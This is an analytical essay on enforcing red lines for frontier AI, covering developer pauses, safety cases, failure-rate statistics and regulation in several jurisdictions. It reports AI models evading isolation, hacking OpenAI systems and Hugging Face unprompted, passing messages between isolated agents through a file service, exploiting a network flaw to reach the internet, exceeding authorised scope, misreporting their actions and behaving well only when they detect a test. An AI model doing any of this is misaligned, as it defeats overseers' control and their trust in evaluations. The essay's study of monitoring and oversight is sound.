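A more serious incident followed when OpenAI tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, having reduced their safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

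OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running research tasks in which they could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller ones continued. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

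OpenAI also introduced a stopping rule. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. It relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

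The August pause was costly and probably wise, but OpenAI did not present it as required by its Preparedness Framework. It said it had wanted time to bring its safeguards up to standard and needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Its managers chose to pause on their own judgement, and other managers might have chosen differently.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It reported the pause and set out new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the safeguards. Training now takes place offline, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

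During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that, in internal tests, the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope of what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed it by weeks rather than years. Even so, OpenAI held back an almost finished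 product with a launch date because of its own test results.

In a smaller Chinese example, Z.ai cited the risk of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Z.ai's own announcement, and Tse and colleagues repeat it in the framework they wrote with the company. The staged release gave Z.ai several chances to stop before it published the weights, after which it could no longer do so.

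These cases show that developers sometimes act against their immediate commercial interest, but not how often, because companies have much more reason to announce that they held a model back than that they ignored a warning and released one.

### Arguments for and against

Speed is a strong argument for leaving some decisions with developers. If a model is breaking out of its test environment, someone has to stop it within minutes, and no regulator could read the logs and issue an order in that time. This argument applies mainly to emergencies. Setting a threshold or deciding on a release takes weeks, long enough for someone outside the company to take part. Even in emergencies, a public authority could require companies to have a 30-minute rule and check afterwards that they followed it.

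Developers also have the best access to their models and much of the expertise. OpenAI's staff found the problem with its long-running model by watching it work inside the company, where outside testers might never have seen it. But the company's own tests had missed the problem. The staff's access helped them notice it, which is a reason to give outsiders similar access rather than do without them.

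Finally, self-certification needs no agreement between states. OpenAI and Z.ai both held models back without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to reach one. But each company's restraint binds only that company. If one developer shelves a model, a competitor can still release an equally dangerous one without breaking any promise of its own.

A developer that certifies its own model has a conflict of interest, because it also profits from selling the model. The risk of being hurt by an accident gives it some reason to be careful, but more for some red lines than for others. A model that escapes during testing may damage its developer's own systems, as OpenAI found. If a criminal uses a released model to make a weapon, most of the harm falls on strangers, so the developer has less reason to be careful.

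Competition makes this worse, and the companies largely agree. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI has proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds, but it has not specified the first one. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each can verify. The companies defend these conditions by arguing that pausing alone might hand the lead to someone less careful. They may well be right, but that would be a reason for a common rule enforced by someone other than the developers.

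The last objection is that a company can rewrite a threshold as its model approaches it. Companies can fairly answer that the science changes quickly and that a threshold from 2024 may now measure the wrong thing. In August, OpenAI promised changes to its framework that would add safeguards. New evidence about danger is a good reason to move a threshold, but a competitor's lower standards are not, because they have no bearing on whether the company's own model is safe. At present, the company changing the threshold also decides which of these reasons applies.

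Self-certification is therefore much more convincing as a way to detect problems and stop a dangerous run quickly than as a way to decide what counts as safe enough. OpenAI itself now asks for more than self-certification. In October 2026 it called on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A few weeks earlier, it had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

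## Can a safety case show that a model will stay within a red line?

OpenAI would ideally like the documentation for each training run to amount to a safety case, the structured argument that the Venice signatories wanted for models above a threshold. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why passing its tests means the system is safe, and a reviewer can look for flaws in the explanation.

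The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running an offshore installation in British waters until the safety regulator had accepted its safety case. Britain's armed forces require safety cases for their aircraft, and makers of civil airliners must show regulators that a catastrophic failure would happen only about once per billion flight hours.

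Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the company argues that its design meets it. This suits a new technology because nobody yet knows what detailed rules to write for it.

### A sketch for biological weapons

A safety case breaks a top claim into sub-claims that together would make it true. Each sub-claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through its own website and claims that it gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It first has to define "meaningful". One option is to give novices a set of harmless stand-in laboratory tasks, and to count help as meaningful if the model raises their success rate by more than an agreed amount over novices who have only a search engine. A much simplified case might then look like this:

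- Top claim: this version of the model, with its current safeguards, gives nobody meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
  - The developer knows the important ways in which the model could help. Evidence: a list that biosecurity specialists compiled. Argument: a second group, working separately, found nothing to add.
  - For some of these, the model is too weak to help. Evidence: the trial with novices. Argument: the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, so a poor result reflects the model and not the testers.
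  - For the rest, safeguards stop the help from reaching the user. Evidence: thousands of disguised requests that the model refused or a filter blocked. Argument: the requests resemble those that a real attacker would make.
  - Nobody can avoid the safeguards by stealing the model. Evidence: attempted break-ins by a hired security team. Argument: the team was at least as skilled as the likely thieves.
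  - If any of this stops being true, the developer will notice and act in time. Evidence: monitoring records and drills. Argument: the drills covered the most likely failures.

Most of the doubt about a safety case concerns the arguments that link its evidence to its claims. A reviewer can usually confirm that a test took place, but must judge whether the requests resembled a real attacker's. AI developers sometimes leave the argument out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped to write, sets out a case that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Feakins and colleagues object that it attaches evidence to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two.

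The claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous is also getting harder to make for the strongest models. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical risk, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release such a model only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, so its safety case has to rest mostly on safeguards. Such a case can support the claim that a model will not help someone cause biological or chemical harm, but it cannot show compliance with a stricter red line that forbids developers to build a model able to help.

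### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose testers send the model 3,000 disguised requests for help with a weapon and it refuses every one. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 tests the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

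The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. Over a million real attempts, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

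Some published figures are much weaker than this. Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on biological weapons for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). If the model refused real attempts at the same rate, 20,000 in a million would get an answer. Many of those answers would be useless to an attacker, who also needs materials and laboratory skill, so getting an answer is still far from having a weapon. But a red line has no exceptions, and no number of successful tests can prove that a model will never cross one. At most, a safety case can show that a breach is improbable, and someone has to decide how improbable it must be.

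Even the 0.1% depends on three assumptions: that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent of one another, and that the model behaves the same way whether or not people are testing it. The table gives invented examples of what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

| Situation | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 0.1% | up to about 1,000 |
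| 1% of real attempts use an untested trick that works half the time | about 0.6% | up to about 6,000 |
| The 3,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, and the model treats all rewordings alike | 3% | up to about 30,000 |
| The model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well only in those | 1% | up to about 10,000 |
| The model recognises every test | none | unknown |

Tests often fail to resemble real use because attackers look for whatever the testers missed and share what they find. Tests and real use can also differ without any attacker, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which short tests would tend to miss.

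Independence is also easy to lose. Testers commonly generate thousands of prompts from a few templates, so they learn less than they would from the same number of independent prompts. Agents can break independence too, by exchanging messages between test runs, which are then no longer separate trials. 日本時事新聞 reports that during the July 2026 tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal software service and used it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

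The most worrying assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, because more testing does not resolve the doubt. A model that recognises tests could pass three million as easily as 3,000. Developers can look for signs of such recognition in a model's written reasoning or internal activity, but that evidence differs in kind from a count of refusals and is much harder to quantify.

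Developers can reduce the number of failures by adding safeguards. A filter that catches 99% of the answers the model should have refused would cut 1,000 failures to ten, provided that the model and the filter fail independently. If the same disguised request gets past both, the filter adds very little. OpenAI now combines four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring. Developers making a safety case for such a system would have to argue that no single trick could defeat several layers at once.

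The same calculation applies to aviation. To show by testing alone that an aircraft will fail catastrophically no more than once per billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of flight without such a failure, which would take a single aircraft some 340,000 years. Manufacturers rely instead on knowing how parts fail and designing around those failures. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions taken throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI developers have much less to substitute for testing, since nobody can yet explain a frontier model's behaviour the way an engineer can explain a turbine's.

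### How AI developers use safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* helped bring the method to the field in 2024, when nobody had a clear idea of what a safety case for a frontier model would look like. The UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on the question that year and has since published templates and sketches, which are deliberately partial. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a comprehensive case covering all of a model's risks throughout its life did not seem feasible at the time.

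Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a promise in Anthropic's policy to write "an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Under this policy, Anthropic decides what is acceptable.

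OpenAI has gone into the most detail. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026 cover frontier reinforcement learning runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, summarises them for a Chinese financial news site. The safety case for a run should cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. In the part on training, the developer should track whether the model detects that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Someone from another team then looks for gaps in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the company should immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

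In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. According to EconoTimes, the company says stronger evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Covering training is still an advance. Feakins and colleagues criticise most AI safety cases for concentrating on release, when the developer has already made the most important decisions. But a case written before training has its own weakness, because the developer has no finished model to test and must predict what it will be able to do.

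A safety case that assumes a model will be stopped promptly can be wrong even when monitoring works. On 20 September, eight days before the guidelines appeared, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors caught it within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The rule OpenAI had set in August allowed 30 minutes.

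Chinese scientists have endorsed safety cases more clearly than Chinese companies have used them. The chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Venice statement, but neither Zhipu nor any other Chinese developer appears to have published a full safety case for a model. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI compares test results with yellow and red lines. Those results could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the framework does not require an argument connecting them to a conclusion about the model's safety. The idea has at least reached a wider Chinese audience. 卜 described OpenAI's guidelines as drawing a safety red line for training, and warned that they could lengthen training cycles and raise compliance costs.

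A company that publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, would find a safety case especially hard to write. Users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the developer can't argue that refusals will prevent misuse and has to argue that the model is too weak to help with it. That argument becomes less believable as models get stronger. Western open-weight developers face the same problem, but fewer of the leading Western models are open.

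### Who judges the case?

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

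Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for this practice of writing a safety case to confirm a decision already made. They also complain of "shelf-ware", a case that nobody opens again after approval, and Feakins and colleagues trace that complaint to 2008. Both dangers seem greater for AI than for aircraft, because developers set launch dates months ahead and a model's behaviour may change as users connect it to new tools. The AI researcher Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is a fair reply, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were also supposed to be collecting evidence in this way.

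When the company reviews the case, the reviewers know the model well and can act quickly. OpenAI's September guidelines are stricter than its Preparedness Framework, which lets the leadership overrule the internal advisers. According to 卜, the reviewers include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto a run. The dissenting report should also make paper safety less likely. But the reviewers and the dissenter all work for the same company and may share the same mistaken belief. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A colleague writing a dissenting report might well have underestimated it too.

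A paid auditor brings a fresh view and can compare several companies, but one that rejects too many cases may lose its clients. The Nimrod case shows that hiring an independent adviser does not guarantee independent advice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards on site, with protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. OpenAI has also backed two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Protocols and standards like these make an auditor's opinion more trustworthy, but the developer can still ignore it unless a law or contract requires the auditor's approval before the developer goes ahead.

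A state authority can have the power to reject a safety case, as Britain's offshore regulator does. It also has no stake in the launch, unless the government sees the company as a national champion. Its main difficulty is a lack of expertise. An authority that depends on the developer to supply test results and explain them may end up approving whichever safety case is best written. The flexibility that makes safety cases attractive adds to the problem, since two competent authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

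For a red line, the best of these arrangements seems to be a state authority with outside auditors working for it, and the company's own review as an earlier filter. The authority would still need a standard to judge by. OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds does not supply one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, it leaves open how a developer would pass even the first check. An authority could set the acceptable failure rate and the test conditions before the developer runs any tests, because once the results are in, everyone knows which standard would let the launch go ahead.

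## What can Western regulators do when a developer crosses a line?

A state authority can block a model over a weak safety case only if the law gives it the power to withhold permission. Licensing gives it that power by requiring approval in advance, as most countries do for new medicines. Under supervision, a company may go ahead without approval as long as it meets certain duties. If it does not, the authority investigates, orders changes or imposes fines.

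The difference matters most when the authority does not yet understand a model. A licensing authority can withhold approval until it does, whereas a supervisor may still be asking questions after the model has gone on sale. But licensing needs a large expert staff, and a slow authority would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. No Western legislature has chosen licensing for frontier models. The European Union and a few American states supervise them, Britain relies on cooperation, and the White House has used other powers in a way that critics call licensing without a law.

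### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets red lines by banning a short list of practices, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases with photographs scraped from the internet. These bans limit what people do with AI, and none matches a red line in the Beijing statement.

For frontier models, the Act imposes duties instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify what level of risk is too high.

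Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said in February 2026 that legislators chose this approach so that the rules could follow the technology, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is a real stopping rule, although each company decides in advance how much of each risk it would accept. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale.

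Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission. Meta refused to sign when it came out in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and has to show in some other way that it meets them.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to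 €600 million, but losing the European market could cost it more.

The Commission calls the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or ordered a recall. Four months is a short time to finish a formal case, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the lack of formal action reflects cooperation by developers or reluctance to enforce.

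The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's digital omnibus, a proposal to delay other parts of the Act, does not directly affect the office's powers over these models.

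### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties based on computing costs. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

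SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Developers also publish a report with each new frontier model. Every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

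SB 53 is strongest where it holds companies to their own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework, or makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and it is trivial for the largest developers.

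Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts these reports from public-records requests. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027.

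SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, mostly as an event in which people have already been hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The law therefore did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

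New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses similar size thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the closest any American state had come to enacting a red line on frontier models since the veto of SB 1047. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

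Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, so the three states could in effect set a national standard.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which rules would work. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. This approach is sensible for risks that give some warning, but less convincing for a red line, where the evidence may appear only when the harm occurs. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs stronger independent evaluation, fuller incident reports and a way to address AI that fully automates AI research, a danger close to the first of the Beijing red lines.

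### Washington

Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier models, and for the past year the Trump administration has tried to weaken the state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a group under the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and attached conditions to some federal funding, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025).

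A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so the administration needs Congress to do it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted a bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. Congress does not appear to have passed it or any similar bill by early December, so developers still have to obey SB 53. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at an override, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

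The White House has taken more control over the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

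Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this took the models away from the public altogether for a time, although the Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a wider release "the green light".

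CNBC then reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI previously made themselves. The version of the story in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of President Trump, calls this "de facto licensing". The label has merit even if one doesn't share the think tank's view of the president's motives. OpenAI confirmed in a statement that the government asked for a limited release, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product has good reason to wait for approval. Still, a request is not a legal prohibition, and there is no public evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

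The system may not even count as licensing, since a licensing law would normally set out what applicants must prove, how long the authority has to decide and where applicants can appeal. Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Under these conditions, the government can stop a dangerous model, but it can also stop a safe one or let a favoured company through, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

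For a proper American licensing law, Congress would have to give an agency the authority to license models, which none clearly has now. If courts treat a model's outputs as protected speech, a law requiring advance approval would also need clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. It sees two bills that have been introduced, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this.

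On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the order gives developers no safety duties. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term keeps the existing legal definition and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft another for Congress. That new definition might eventually change which systems a federal law covers. Technology executives signed a separate accord on regulating themselves. Deadline, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as "morally binding", which would not make it enforceable in court.

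### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not enacted any. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

More general laws cover some cases. If a model leaks personal data, the company responsible must usually tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, and can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer, but prosecutors must show that a person knowingly did so, which would be difficult if an AI agent acted on its own. Britain has no equivalent of its offshore safety rules for AI, so a developer can release a frontier model there without giving anyone a safety case.

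### One self-replicating model under five sets of rules

Suppose the hypothetical model that copied itself to mock servers in its developer's own tests belongs to a large American company. The company's testers get this result on 7 December 2026, and it plans to release the model in Europe, Britain and the United States on 15 January 2027. The model is above every size threshold, and the company has signed the European code.

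The table also covers a worse case, in which the model copies itself to a real outside server on 10 December and staff notice the same day.

| Jurisdiction | After the mock test | If a copy reaches a real server | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess the risk of losing control; send the AI Office a model report by 15 January | First report within five days, by 15 December | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall |
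| California | Follow its own framework; publish a report by 15 January | Report by 25 December, if the escape meets the definition of an incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York | No duty until 1 January; then much as in California | No duty in December; from January, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government | Voluntarily offer up to 30 days' access, starting by 16 December | No specific duty | None specific, but export controls are possible |
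| United Kingdom | No specific duty | None, unless personal data leaks | None specific to frontier models |

The mock test alone does not oblige the company to report urgently to anyone. It hurt nobody, so it is not a serious incident under the AI Act, and California's rule on deceptive models excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. California might learn of the result from the company's next summary of internal risks, which could be almost three months away. The AI Office might hear earlier, in one of its dialogues with the company.

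The escape is more serious, but the reporting duties still don't cover every case. The European code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious security breaches, which explicitly include a model copying its own weights out of the company. In California, an escape that injured nobody would have to be reported only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the statute describes. A model that escaped through a badly configured server without hiding anything might not qualify.

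In California, whether the company may release the model in January depends mostly on its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model that can replicate itself, releasing it would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the attorney general would have to argue that the safeguards were inappropriate. The company could also change its framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

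The AI Office has more room to act. The company may conclude that its safeguards make the risk acceptable, but the office can disagree, test the model itself and require changes. The office would have five and a half weeks, over Christmas, to do this before the release, and the company does not need its permission to go ahead. If the company used the model only inside its American offices, the AI Act might not apply, because the Act's duties fall on those who put models on the European market.

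### Do any of these laws enforce a red line?

European rules arguably let regulators enforce a red line. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk, so a company cannot remove that duty by rewriting its own policy. Signatories of the code of practice have promised not to proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable, and the Commission can take a model off the market even when the developer thinks it is safe. The Commission could therefore treat self-replication as a red line without a new statute.

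The case against is that nobody has told developers where the line is. Neither the Act nor the code forbids a model that can copy itself. Self-replication is one of several abilities that signatories weigh when they assess the risk of losing control. Two companies could get the same test result and apply different limits without either breaking its promises. The Commission can choose whether to intervene and has said it prefers dialogue, so any red line it enforces is weaker than one that applies automatically.

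The American state laws require a company to follow its own published policy, which is an improvement on the voluntary promises that several developers have watered down. But a company could still adopt a policy with no red lines and comply fully. Defenders of the laws can answer that publication makes weak policies embarrassing, and that competitors, customers and courts in later lawsuits will read them. Publication probably does discourage the worst policies, but this depends on someone outside the company noticing the weakness and caring about it.

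The US federal government has stopped a release, which neither the EU nor California appears to have done, but it has published no rule that a developer could follow or break. The European system seems the closest to enforcing a red line because it already has an authority with legal powers and a serious penalty. The AI Office could do most of what is still needed by publishing, for each of the code's four risks, the test results it would refuse to accept from any developer.

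## What can Chinese regulators do when a developer crosses a line?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, it must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and wait for the CAC to accept the filing. The EU and the American states have no such requirement. The filing is formally a registration, but it can work as an approval. The CAC designed the process mainly to control online content, so it might not stop a model that crossed one of the Beijing statement's red lines.

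The procedure is not based on a general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write separate rules for each new technology and rely on older laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

### Filing and the security assessment

The rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Selling access through a programming interface (API) counts as a service. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

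The company first assesses its service against a national standard, or pays a specialist firm to do so. The company then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to the national office in Beijing. If the CAC accepts the application, the service gets a filing number and can launch.

*Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, groups the security requirements under training data, the model and the running of the service. Companies must check where their data came from, control what the model produces, monitor it and handle complaints. Much of this work concerns content. The rules forbid material that endangers national security or the socialist system, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. The assessment does not appear to test whether a model can copy itself to another server,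 so a model with that ability could still pass.

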